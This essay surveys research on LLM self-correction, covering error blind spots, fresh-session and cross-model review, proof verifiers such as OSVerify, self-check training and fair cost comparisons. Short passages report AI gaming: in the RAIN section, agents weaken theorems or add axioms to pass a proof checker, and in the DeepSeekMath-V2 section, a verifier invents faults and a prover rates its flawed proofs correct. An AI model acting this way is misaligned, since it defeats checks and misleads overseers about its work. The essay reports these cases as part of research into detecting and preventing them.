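Accuracy here is the share of items on which the model still reaches the right final answer. A blind spot of 0% means the position of the error makes no difference, and 100% means the model never recovers from an internal error. Fourteen open models without reasoning training had an average blind spot of 64.5% on 2,047 items ranging from trivial sums to multi-step maths.

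Most closed models can't be tested this way because they don't let the user write the start of their reply. Claude 3.5 Haiku had a blind spot of 52.5% and Claude Sonnet 4 had one of 41.4%. Reasoning models had almost none. Tsui attributes the difference to training data. A typical training example for ordinary chat models contains no words such as "wait" or "hmm", while a typical example in two large collections written by reasoning models contains dozens.

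A model can have a small blind spot without being good at correction. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model had a blind spot of 0.5% on one dataset, but it reached the right answer only 49% of the time in either version of that dataset.

Tsui recorded the activations (the numbers a network computes as it reads) of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B at the end of each error, and averaged the difference between the internal and external versions. Subtracting this average moved a model's activations towards those for external errors. The models then corrected more of their internal errors, and the effect grew as the strength of the subtraction rose from 1 to 3. A random change of the same size generally did little. Tsui computed the average difference on school maths problems, but subtracting it also worked on the other two datasets. At a strength of 5 the change could be too large, and Llama's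 accuracy on the simplest questions fell from 48.6% to 27.3%.

This is good evidence that the model had the ability, but it's less clear that authorship suppresses it. The model is expected to respond to a user's message that contains an error, whereas it might stop right after an error in its own reply. The test can't separate these two explanations, so Tsui attributes the effect to the error's role in the conversation.

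A loop with a separate estimate call already puts the draft in the prompt, so it should avoid much of this blind spot. The errors it still misses probably have other causes. When Tsui moved natural errors that models had left uncorrected into a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The 64.5% comes from planted errors and isn't an estimate of how many more errors a better arrangement would catch.

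For a model that answers in a single call, the simplest remedy is to add the word "Wait" after the answer, which reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. But every test item contained an error, so the experiment didn't measure how often "Wait" makes a model abandon a right answer. When prompted with "Are you sure?", Llama3-8B abandoned almost half of its right answers on BoolQ.

### Reviewing in a fresh session

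An operator who drafts and checks in one long conversation can move the check to a new session with almost no extra effort. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this with 30 Korean texts (code, technical documents and presentation scripts) written by Claude Opus 4.6. Song planted five errors in each text and had the same model review them under four conditions, with three runs of each. The figures are percentages.

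| Review | What the reviewer sees | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same session | The whole conversation | 26.2 | 28.3 | 27.1 |
| Same session, second review | The conversation and the first review | 21.0 | 22.7 | 21.7 |
| New session with the request | The original prompt and the text | 27.4 | 21.8 | 23.8 |
| New session | Only the text | 31.5 | 27.1 | 28.6 |

Recall is the share of planted errors that the reviewer found, and precision is the share of the reviewer's reports that matched a planted error. The second review in the same session controls for the effect of looking twice. The new session with the original request tests whether knowing what the user asked for helps the reviewer.

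The new session beat the second review in the old one, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004). Its lead over a single review in the same session is only 1.5 points and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26). The first version of the paper claimed a clear win over the single review too, but Song withdrew that claim after an audit of one same-session run. The audit found that 92% of the run's error descriptions also appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. The table excludes the run because there was no way to confirm that the descriptions were unedited model output.

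The language also differed, with the model reviewing in Korean in the old session and in English in the new ones. The scoring program compared its reports with Korean descriptions of the errors, which could have helped or hurt the new sessions. The new sessions' results also varied a lot, with F1 scores of 37.2, 25.0 and 23.7 in the three runs.

A second review therefore seems best done in a new session, but there's little reason to expect it to do better than a first one. Even the best condition missed nearly three quarters of the planted errors. The operator should leave out the conversation about how the draft was written, but a reviewer checking a translation for accuracy still needs the source.

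### Using a different model

A model that misread the source when writing the draft may well misread it again when checking the draft, even in a new session. A different model might not make the same mistake.

In *STELLAR COLOSSEUM*, Lin, Woodruff and colleagues (2026) tested this with a system that writes long mathematical proofs. They ran it on 300 research-level theorems, once with Gemini 3.1 Pro and once with Gemini 3.7 Flash. An automatic grader with access to a reference proof marked the results.

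| Submitted proof | Correct |
| --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro's | 54.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash's | 55.0% |
| Chosen with Pro's own verifier | 64.7% |
| Chosen with Flash's critiques of Pro's proof | 71.0% |
| The correct one, whenever either was correct | 77.3% |

For the fourth row, Flash wrote eight critiques of each proof by Pro. If Flash judged the proof correct in at least five of them, the system submitted it. Otherwise, the system submitted Flash's own proof. Choosing by Pro's own checks gained 9.7 points over the better single run, and choosing by Flash's critiques gained 16, out of a possible 22.3. The two checks may have differed in more than which model did the checking, and the experiment chose between finished proofs instead of revising one. It still suggests that self-checking is useful and that a second model's checks can be better, even when the two models prove about the same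 number of theorems.

The second model can also be smaller. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi et al., 2026) tested how well six models could judge proofs of Olympiad-level problems, using proofs that human experts had graded. Qwen3.5-35B, a fairly small open model, reached a balanced accuracy of 76.6%, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 87.7%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of incorrect proofs rejected, so random guessing scores 50%.

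Small models fell behind mainly by accepting flawed proofs. Their miss rate was 13.3 points higher than the frontier models', but their false-alarm rate was only 1.1 points higher. Their verdicts were also less consistent when they were asked about the same proof again. A small estimator will therefore let more bad drafts through than a frontier model would, but it will wrongly flag only slightly more good ones. This may not hold for translation, where GPT-5.2 marked error spans far better than the smaller models in the same test.

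### Checking the result with a tool

*Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) tests a tool-based check in a commercial agent that edits spreadsheets. The agent's model writes formulas through code that doesn't calculate them, so it never receives their results. The office program LibreOffice recalculates the workbook, and separate code reads the values back. A small model trained for the job then compares these values with the task, and a frontier model fixes whatever the small model flags.

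This check ran on 397 benchmark tasks, of which the agent had got 40 wrong. The small model flagged eight tasks, all of them wrong, and the agent repaired six. So r was 20%, f was 0 and g was 75%, and the check added 1.5 points to the score. LibreOffice's calculations were available for every task, but the small model still had to notice the errors, and it missed 32 of the 40. The estimate clearly limited the gain in this loop, since catching all 40 errors would have led to 30 repairs at the same fix rate.

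When the frontier model that had edited the spreadsheet also did the comparison, the number of repairs fell from six to two. Dastidar attributes the drop to the loss of an independent observer. But the small model was also trained for this comparison, and the test didn't include an independent model without that training. The result also comes from a single run, with a difference of four tasks, in a company's evaluation of its own product.

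Programs are easier to check because the loop can run them. Lin and colleagues' proof-writing system solved 213 of 222 competitive programming problems. When it could also compile its code and run it on sample inputs and on tests it had written itself, it solved 218, a net gain of five out of a possible nine.

A model can still pass a check without doing the task. *RAIN* (2026) studies agents that write proofs in Rocq, a language in which a computer checks each step. An agent can satisfy the checker by changing the theorem to an easier one, or by adding an axiom that assumes what it was supposed to prove. To prevent this, *RAIN* saves the original statement, compares it with the final one, and rejects any shortcut around the proof. Operators who let a model edit its own tests need the same precaution.

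Ordinary code can check that a translation preserves numbers, names and glossary terms, but no tool can verify its meaning nearly as reliably as a proof checker verifies logic.

### Splitting the estimate in two

Asking for more errors usually brings more false alarms. Naik and colleagues had this problem when they used Claude Code, a coding agent, to search for prompts that would help GPT-OSS-120B find errors in 140 flawed proofs. The model tended to repeat a faulty argument and approve it, or to fill a gap with its own reasoning without mentioning the gap. One of the better prompts uses the second tendency by having the model repair the proof, then reject the proof if the repair was more than trivial.

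The search produced 12 prompts. The strictest one found 108 of the 140 errors, and together they found all but three. But some rejected correct proofs too often, up to 37.3% of the time. Rejecting a proof whenever any prompt flags an error would be worse, since even 12 independent checks with a false-alarm rate of 10% each would reject 72% of correct proofs.

One solution is to have a model judge each proof several times and count the votes. Naik and colleagues settled on 12 calls, five with a general prompt and seven with specialized ones, and accepted a proof if at least eight returned a verdict of "correct". On one benchmark, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, about the same as the frontier models.

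A vote can also drown out the one check that found a real error. OSVerify, a system that Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) describe in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, checks the objections instead of counting them. It splits the estimate between two roles:

- The proposer looks for anything that might be wrong. It examines the whole solution, then each half, then each quarter, always with the full text in view. Its job is to miss as little as possible, so false alarms don't matter much at this stage.
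- The validator receives one proposed error at a time and decides whether it is unreal, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution. It does this 16 times for each error.

The system rejects a solution if the share of "serious" verdicts for any one error reaches a set threshold.

Nie and colleagues tested the idea that confirming a specific error is easier than finding one. They measured how well a model's scores separate right from wrong, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.68 when it judged whole solutions and 0.90 when it judged single proposed errors.

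They then compared complete systems by the percentage of wrong solutions each could reject (r) while rejecting at most 5% of the right ones (f ≤ 5%). The table shows r for each system. Putnam100 contains solutions to university competition problems, Hard2Verify contains model-written solutions that mathematicians have annotated, and FirstProof-Eval contains solutions to research problems.

| Method, all with GPT-OSS-120B | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
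| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One verdict | 0 | 54.4 | 0 |
| Vote of 16 verdicts | 38.4 | 69.2 | 35.9 |
| OSVerify | 70.4 | 84.7 | 58.0 |

A zero means a single verdict couldn't stay within the limit. More votes helped only up to a point, because voting measures the model's existing judgement more precisely without improving it. OSVerify also did better on FirstProof-Eval when both methods used the same number of tokens, so the extra calls don't explain its lead.

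The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because the test sets are small. Liu (2026) reports in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that they contain 50, 37 and 35 correct solutions, so a 5% limit allows two false alarms on Putnam100 and one on each of the others. Nie and colleagues also chose the thresholds on the same solutions they used for scoring, so a threshold set in advance would probably do a little worse. They use "false negative" for a correct solution that was rejected, while Naik and colleagues use it for a wrong solution that was accepted, so the two papers' false-negative figures can't be compared directly.

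About half or more of the solutions in these test sets were wrong. When most drafts are right, even this kind of check can flag more right drafts than wrong ones. If 950 of 1,000 drafts are right, a check that flags 70% of wrong drafts (r) and 5% of right ones (f) will flag about 35 wrong drafts and 48 right ones.

The validator can only confirm errors that the proposer finds, and on Hard2Verify it had already reached that ceiling. Validating ten proposed errors also takes 160 calls. But the validator can work with other proposers. On Hard2Verify, adding one to a multi-agent debate raised the debate's detection rate from 78.8% to 84.6% at the same 5% limit. A translation loop could similarly check whether each reported error is real and worth fixing. Nobody seems to have measured how well that would work, but it would be easy to try.

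### Proofs at full scale

Mathematicians have begun to use these methods on real papers. Liu, who helped develop OSVerify, says that twelve rounds of review by Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no error in an early draft of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory question that had been open for over 55 years. OSVerify, using the older GPT-5.6 Sol, found an error and suggested fixes for the three places it affected.

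In another case, OSVerify found a major error in a proof that GPT-6 Pro had drafted. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three further AI reviews found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found another error that invalidated it. These cases are impressive, but success stories can't show how often such a system objects to sound papers.

Lin and colleagues' system applies the whole loop to a single proof. It first compares possible strategies and doesn't start writing until one is concrete enough. It then divides the proof into sections and records which sections depend on which. Reviewers criticize each candidate text, and the system keeps their objections with the text when it merges several candidates into one. If a section fails its review, the system rewrites only that section. Finally, reviewers check the whole proof, and the system rejects it if any of them finds a concrete fatal error, whatever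 the others concluded.

Gemini 3.1 Pro proved 30.3% of the 300 theorems on its own and 54.0% inside this system. The extra 24 points can't all be due to better error estimates, because the system also explores many strategies in parallel and splits up the work. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Pro, proved 68.0% without the system.

### Training a model to check itself

Training costs the most to set up, but afterwards the improvement comes with every call. The simplest version changes only the format of existing training data. Ordinary fine-tuning shows the model a question and its right answer. Yang and colleagues added a first answer to each question, sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and trained the model to finish with the right one. The model thus saw examples of both keeping and fixing an answer. They tested this on Llama2-7B, with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, as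 one of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark and training | Before | After | CL | CS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BoolQ, ordinary | 63.6 | 63.8 | 75.8 | 42.8 |
| BoolQ, keeping and fixing | 62.4 | 74.0 | 83.7 | 57.8 |
| BoolQ, keeping only | 53.8 | 53.8 | 99.1 | 1.0 |
| GSM8K, ordinary | 39.3 | 40.3 | 75.2 | 17.7 |
| GSM8K, keeping and fixing | 36.0 | 44.2 | 89.9 | 18.4 |
| MMLU, ordinary | 48.6 | 48.9 | 70.3 | 28.6 |
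| MMLU, keeping and fixing | 51.2 | 55.5 | 85.5 | 24.0 |

The mixture gave the best final accuracy on all three benchmarks, and on BoolQ it worked best when about 40% of the examples showed the model keeping its answer. The fix rate rose substantially only on BoolQ, where the model can fix a wrong answer just by switching between yes and no. On GSM8K and MMLU, the training mostly taught the model to leave right answers alone, which is useful but isn't the same as getting better at finding errors.

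*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang et al., 2024) reports the same limit for Gemini 1.5 Flash on competition maths. The last two columns are percentages of all problems.

| Training examples | First answer | Second answer | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| The model's successful corrections | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
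| The same, plus right answers kept | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| The same, plus right answers kept | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the model had stopped changing its answers. As training went on, the model also got better at correcting a fixed set of old answers but worse at correcting its new ones, because it no longer made the same mistakes.

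SCoRe trains a model by reinforcement learning on its own current answers, rewarding correct ones. The first stage rewards good second answers while keeping first answers close to the original model's. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus for improving between them. Before training, second answers were 11.2 points worse than first answers, and afterwards they were 4.4 points better. The paper reports this as a 15.6-point improvement in self-correction, but most of it comes from removing the original loss. The share of problems where the model changed a right answer to a wrong one fell from 15.8% to 1.4%. The correction prompt began with "There might be an error in the solution above", which may have made the original loss larger.

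Rewarding the final answer doesn't teach a model to describe errors accurately. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier to list the faults in a proof and score it 0, 0.5 or 1, with experts' scores as the target. They noticed that the verifier could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score while inventing its faults. So they trained a second checker to judge whether the listed faults were real and justified the score, much as OSVerify's validator does. After they added its judgment to the reward, the average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. The second checker also measured that improvement, so it may be overstated.

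When the proof-writing model had to assess its proof in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues then made honest self-assessment worth 24% of the model's reward. After that, the model could choose the better of its own proofs, and its proofs improved over as many as eight attempts.

For each of the hardest problems, the model wrote 64 proofs and assessed each one 64 times, making 4,096 assessments before the first revision. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. With this method, it solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. These results show that a model can learn to critique its own proofs usefully, though they are a year old and AI has since gone far beyond competition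 problems.

OSVerify's validator is a more recent example of such training. Nie and colleagues treated every error proposed in a correct solution as a false alarm. For wrong solutions, they gave an untrained copy of the model the reference answer and had it judge the proposed errors, counting an error as real if at least three of five verdicts agreed. At the 5% limit, training raised the detection rate from 70.4% to 89.6% on Putnam100, which resembles part of the training data. On the unfamiliar FirstProof-Eval, the rate rose only from 58.0% to 62.3%, and on Hard2Verify it fell from 84.7% to 83.2%.

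Much less training may be enough to change how a model behaves. Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections, almost none of them about maths, and its blind spot on the maths tests shrank by 76%. But on the hardest of the three sets, the model still recovered from only 23% of its internal errors.

### What still counts as intrinsic, and what stays broken

Using a fresh session is still intrinsic self-correction, because the same model does all the work and receives no new information. Splitting the estimate is also intrinsic if the model that wrote the draft plays both other roles. That was not the case in the OSVerify benchmarks, where, for example, frontier models wrote the wrong Putnam solutions. Feedback from a second model or a tool is external.

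Training is harder to classify. A model trained with SCoRe meets Huang and colleagues' definition because it corrects itself without help when in use, but it learned to do so from answer keys. For tasks without answer keys, the operator may have to pay experts for labels, as Shao and colleagues did at first.

A better error estimate doesn't give a model the skill to fix its errors. On the competition problems that DeepSeekMath-V2 didn't fully solve, it usually identified the real faults in its proofs but couldn't repair them. A list of errors also isn't enough to fix a draft that was wrong from the start. In that case, the system by Lin and colleagues goes back to looking for a new strategy. In the Lean experiments, starting again often worked better than repair, even with exact error messages.

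Professional annotators often disagree about minor errors, and a better estimate can't settle their disagreements. If a self-correction loop is meant to polish style, the operator has to decide whose preferences count before trying to improve the estimate.

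## Testing whether the loop is worth its cost

A loop can raise the average score and still be a poor use of money. In the earlier example with 1,000 drafts, 1,180 extra calls produced ten more right answers, or 118 calls for each one. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the value of a right answer and on what else the same calls could have been used for.

### A test to run

The test compares three ways of handling the same inputs: a single call with the best available prompt, the complete loop, and repeated sampling with the same budget as the loop. For short answers, repeated sampling means taking a majority vote, and for translations, it means generating several and using a quality metric or another model to choose one.

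1. Collect several hundred inputs typical of the real work, and don't use any of them while writing the prompts.
2. Put everything useful from the later prompts into the first one, including requirements, error categories and permission to reason.
3. Run the loop without oracle labels, including in the stopping rule.
4. For each input, record whether the draft and the final output were right, whether the estimate flagged the draft, and how many tokens each call read and wrote.
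5. Give repeated sampling the same average cost as the loop, and have a judge from outside the loop score all three.

The number of calls is an easy but rough measure of the compute a refinement loop uses. TEaR made 2,037 draft calls, 2,037 estimate calls and 693 refine calls on its English–Chinese test, or about 2.3 per translation. The same number of calls could produce two fresh translations of every sentence and a third for one sentence in three. The same number of tokens could produce even more, because an estimation prompt with three annotated examples is much longer than a one-line request to translate.

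*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) shows how to compare self-correction with sampling at exactly the same number of tokens. Mirzaei generated 16 answers to each question, repeatedly drew between 1 and 16 of them, and took the majority vote each time. The resulting curve shows how accurate sampling would be with the same number of tokens as any other method. The count includes every token a method writes, including critiques, but not the tokens the model reads. Leaving those out favours self-correction, because each later call has to read the draft again.

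The log of flags also matters because it shows whether the model ever retried. One of the methods Mirzaei tested, Reflexion, has the model retry when it flags its own answer as wrong. The smallest model never flagged an answer, so Reflexion looked efficient only because it had been reduced to a single call.

### What makes a test fair

Kamoi and colleagues argue that researchers often mix up three questions, each of which needs a different experiment:

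| Question | What the experiment needs |
| --- | --- |
| Can a model improve its own best draft unaided? | No outside information, and a strong first prompt |
| Can it do so with tools, search or extra training? | The same help for the first draft, as far as possible |
| Is the final output better than other methods produce? | Strong rivals at a comparable cost |

None of these experiments may use oracle labels. Kamoi and colleagues call a setup unrealistic if it uses information that real users lack, and unfair if it gives the correction step something it withholds from the first draft. RARR, for example, is unfair because it searches the web to check a draft when it could have searched before writing one. Using a code interpreter is fair, since there is nothing to run until the model has written some code.

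A 2024 survey found no major study that showed a prompted model correcting itself on general tasks under fair conditions. One method, for example, used the correct answers to decide which drafts to leave unchanged. On one benchmark, Reflexion told the model whether its answer matched the correct one. Some of Self-Refine's prompts for first drafts contained worked examples with wrong labels, while its correction prompts had correct ones. The survey made an exception for tasks whose answers split into parts that are easy to check, such as listing politicians born in New York.

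Kamoi and colleagues also say that studies reporting negative results should use a strong correction prompt. They note that most studies of intrinsic self-correction, including the one by Huang and colleagues, used simple feedback prompts that could be improved.

Among later results, RefineBench comes closest to a fair test of unaided revision, since the model gets no labels or new information between turns. Stav and colleagues' results on Humanity's Last Exam also mostly meet this standard. Their SAT results and TEaR's are weaker evidence because the later prompts contain guidance missing from the first. None of these experiments compared the loop with fresh attempts using the same compute. The Lean experiments made this comparison, at least with an equal number of tries.

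### Is the gain larger than chance?

Suppose a loop fixes 30 answers out of 500 and breaks 20, a gain of 2 percentage points. The exact McNemar test uses only the 50 answers that changed between right and wrong, and treats each as a coin toss. A split at least as uneven as 30 to 20 would occur by luck about one time in five (p ≈ 0.20), so the gain isn't established. The spreadsheet formula is =2*BINOM.DIST(20,50,0.5,TRUE).

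The same gain can be strong or weak evidence, depending on how many answers changed:

| Fixed | Broken | Gain on 500 items | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0 | 2 points | 0.002 |
| 30 | 20 | 2 points | 0.20 |
| 60 | 50 | 2 points | 0.39 |

The test depends on how many answers the loop fixes and how many it breaks, which is another reason to record all four outcomes. If the loop kept fixing 6% of all answers and breaking 4%, a net gain of 2 points, p would fall below 0.05 only after about 1,100 items. A smaller gain can be convincing on a large test set. OLMo-3.1-32B gained only 1.7 points on BoolQ, but it fixed 96 answers and broke 40, a difference that chance would almost never produce. The same calculation can compare the loop with a rival method, using the number of inputs that only the loop got right and the number that only the rival got right.

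Trying many prompts makes lucky results more likely. If ten useless variants each have a 5% chance of passing the test, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The simplest protection is to choose the prompt on one set of inputs and test it once on another. Mirzaei instead made the significance threshold stricter to allow for the number of comparisons. Ten of 36 results stayed significant when the correction was applied separately to each combination of model and benchmark, but only two did when it was applied across all 36. With 150 questions per benchmark, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 5 or 6 points or more.

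COMET gains need the same caution. Suppose a loop revises half of 200 translations, and the score changes among the revised ones have a standard deviation of 5 points. The 95% margin of error on the average gain over all 200 is then about half a point either way. Six of the eight COMET gains in the TEaR preprint, all averages over the same 200 segments, were smaller than that. With the same standard deviation but 2,037 segments and a third of them revised, the margin would be 0.13 points, which makes the published paper's gain of 0.26 COMETKiwi points much more credible. The actual spread may be different, so an operator should calculate it from the change in each segment's score.

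### When the judge resembles the estimate

Even a statistically solid gain may not be a real improvement if the judge misses the same errors as the estimator. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call this metric interference in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*. They had a translation model write 20 Chinese candidates for each English source and used a metric to choose one. They then scored the chosen translations with several metrics, including the one used to choose them.

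| How the translation was chosen | COMET | BLEURT | BLEU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No choice, one translation | 87.22 | 72.89 | 44.46 |
| By COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 40.21 |
| By BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 39.14 |

When each metric picked the translations, its own score rose by more than a point while the other metric's fell slightly. A COMET difference of that size would normally mean that people almost always prefer the higher-scoring system, but Pombal and colleagues warn against reading it that way here. Language models used as judges had the same problem. When Prometheus 2 picked Chinese–English translations, the average rating it gave rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET fell from 81.58 to 80.78.

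A loop doesn't choose among 20 candidates, so the distortion is probably smaller. But a refine step that removes whatever the estimation prompt marks will tend to improve any score from a similar prompt, such as TEaR's MQM score.

Evaluating with a different metric helps only if that metric isn't closely correlated with the one used to choose the outputs. Pombal and colleagues found that correlated metrics also overrate the chosen outputs, and COMET, COMETKiwi and XCOMET belong to one family. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) has a more careful evaluation than most papers. It uses COMETKiwi only to choose translations, scores them with five other metrics, and adds human evaluation for English–Japanese. BLEU is less closely related to the neural metrics, but it can give a good paraphrase a lower score, so a fall in BLEU alone doesn't prove that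 the translations got worse.

Human judges are the best check because their preferences didn't shape the text. They should see the source and both versions, unlabeled and in random order. Only the drafts that changed need judging. The coin-toss calculation works here too, with ties left out. In Feng and colleagues' small test, judges preferred 19 revisions and 9 originals, which gives p ≈ 0.09. That is encouraging, but a few hundred pairs would be far more informative.

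### Revision against fresh attempts

Huang and colleagues had already found that voting beat debate on the same number of responses. Mirzaei repeated this kind of comparison with seven methods, three small Qwen2.5 models and two maths benchmarks, and no method reliably beat repeated sampling at equal token cost. Here are the results for three rounds of Self-Refine:

| Model and benchmark | One call | Self-Refine | Tokens compared with one call | Majority vote for the same tokens |
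| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 72.0 | 72.0 | 6.1 times | 78.3 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 47.3 | 47.3 | 6.1 times | 53.6 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 83.3 | 83.3 | 4.9 times | 88.1 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 61.3 | 58.7 | 4.9 times | 63.7 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 88.7 | 88.7 | 4.7 times | 92.3 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 4.8 times | 73.0 |

The extra tokens produced no net change in five of the six rows. The models were small and the tasks were all maths, so these results are weak evidence about frontier models.

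Some of the weakness may fade as models grow. Mirzaei also had each model pick the best of eight of its own answers, then compared that pick with the most common answer among the eight. The most common answer beat the 1.5B model's pick by 8 and 11 points, but beat the 7B model's by only 1 or 2, which could be chance. But Self-Refine still lost clearly at 7B.

Larger models have a related problem. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) compared independent solutions with chains of revisions in reasoning models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, on competition maths and programming. The independent solutions did better when the number of solutions was the same, and adding a vote to the chains didn't close the gap. Long prompts weren't the cause either, since up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code did no harm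 to independent attempts. The most likely explanation is that the models explored less once they had seen an earlier solution, because they thought for less time and wrote solutions that were more alike. Each revision therefore used fewer tokens than a fresh attempt, so the two methods were not compared at equal token use.

Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) tried to stop revision from wasting computation in *Adaptive Replay Refinement*. Their system revises a solution until the model reproduces it exactly, starts a new one with the remaining budget, and finally takes a vote. With equal computation, it matched majority voting on three of five maths benchmarks and scored up to 7.3 points lower on the other two. On part of MATH500, it took a median of 78.5 seconds per question, compared with 176.5 for majority voting. But the majority-voting system generated many of its samples one after another,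 so an operator who can run them all at once may not see this speedup.

In contrast, *The Sequential Edge* (2025) reports that successive refinement beats independent sampling at matched compute on GPT-OSS, Qwen3 and Kimi-K2 models. According to its title, the advantage comes from a vote weighted by inverse entropy, which gives confident answers more influence, so how the answers are combined may account for some of the difference.

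### Choosing a translation against editing one

In translation, the alternative to editing a draft is choosing among new translations. Entrants in the 2025 WMT error-correction task received a source text, a machine translation and annotations of the translation's quality, and had to improve the translation with few changes. The main measure was the change in COMET score.

*Can QE-informed (Re)Translation lead to Error Correction?* (Padmanabhan, 2025) describes two entries to a translation-correction task. In the first, up to six models translated each text afresh, and COMETKiwi picked the best from their versions and the original. In the second, a 9-billion-parameter model filled in blanks where the marked errors had been. On 6,000 translations from English into six languages, the first entry raised the COMET score by 2.01 points (on a scale of 0 to 100) and won the task, while the second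 lowered it by 1.08.

This comparison doesn't hold compute equal, and the two entries differed in more than editing. One entry kept the original whenever COMETKiwi scored the new versions lower, which happened for nearly half the texts. The editing entry had no similar protection against bad edits. Its editor was also a small model that revised translations from much stronger systems, such as GPT-4.1, and sometimes left stray text in its output. A metric related to COMET chose the winning translations, and there was no human evaluation. A fairer test would use the same model to edit and to retranslate, and the same judge to choose between the original and either the edit or the fresh translation.

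Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* that minimal editing remains hard even with information about quality, and that corrections which improve the scores often move the translation further from the human reference. WMT (2026) includes a task on detecting error-free segments, which a loop has to do before it edits anything.

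### Accuracy against running time

CorrectBench, the benchmark in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, compares self-correction methods on accuracy and cost. These are some of its results on 150 MATH problems:

| Method | Tokens | Calls | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain prompt | 791 | 1.0 | 68.5 |
| Step-by-step prompt | 1,804 | 1.0 | 69.5 |
| RCI (criticize, then improve) | 1,780 | 1.2 | 70.2 |
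| CoVe (answer checking questions) | 2,019 | 1.0 | 75.0 |
| RARR (check against search results) | 533 | 2.0 | 76.3 |
| RATT (retrieval while reasoning) | 2,185 | 3.0 | 78.7 |

RCI used more than twice the tokens of the plain prompt to gain 1.7 points. RARR looks efficient, but its two calls, one of which has to check a draft, oddly used fewer tokens than one plain answer. The benchmark's efficiency score divides accuracy by tokens times calls, so it penalizes the extra calls twice and ranks the plain prompt first.

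A better first prompt accounts for some of the gains but not all. On GSM8K, the average over several models was 86.5% with the plain prompt, 92.0% with the step-by-step prompt and 91.7% with Self-Refine. In the same results, the MATH scores were 75.1%, 72.6% and 81.8%, respectively. The largest gain, from 18.6% to 40.7% on GPQA, is doubtful because the starting score is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The test sets contain only about 100 questions each, and the main results have no error bars.

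In CorrectBench, self-correction generally took longer than either single-call prompt on the three models timed: Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3, which CorrectBench classes as a reasoning model, was notably slower than the other two and gained little. Part of its slowness may be due to the provider's servers rather than the model. An obvious alternative for a reasoning model is one call with a larger thinking budget, but CorrectBench doesn't test this or repeated sampling with equal compute.
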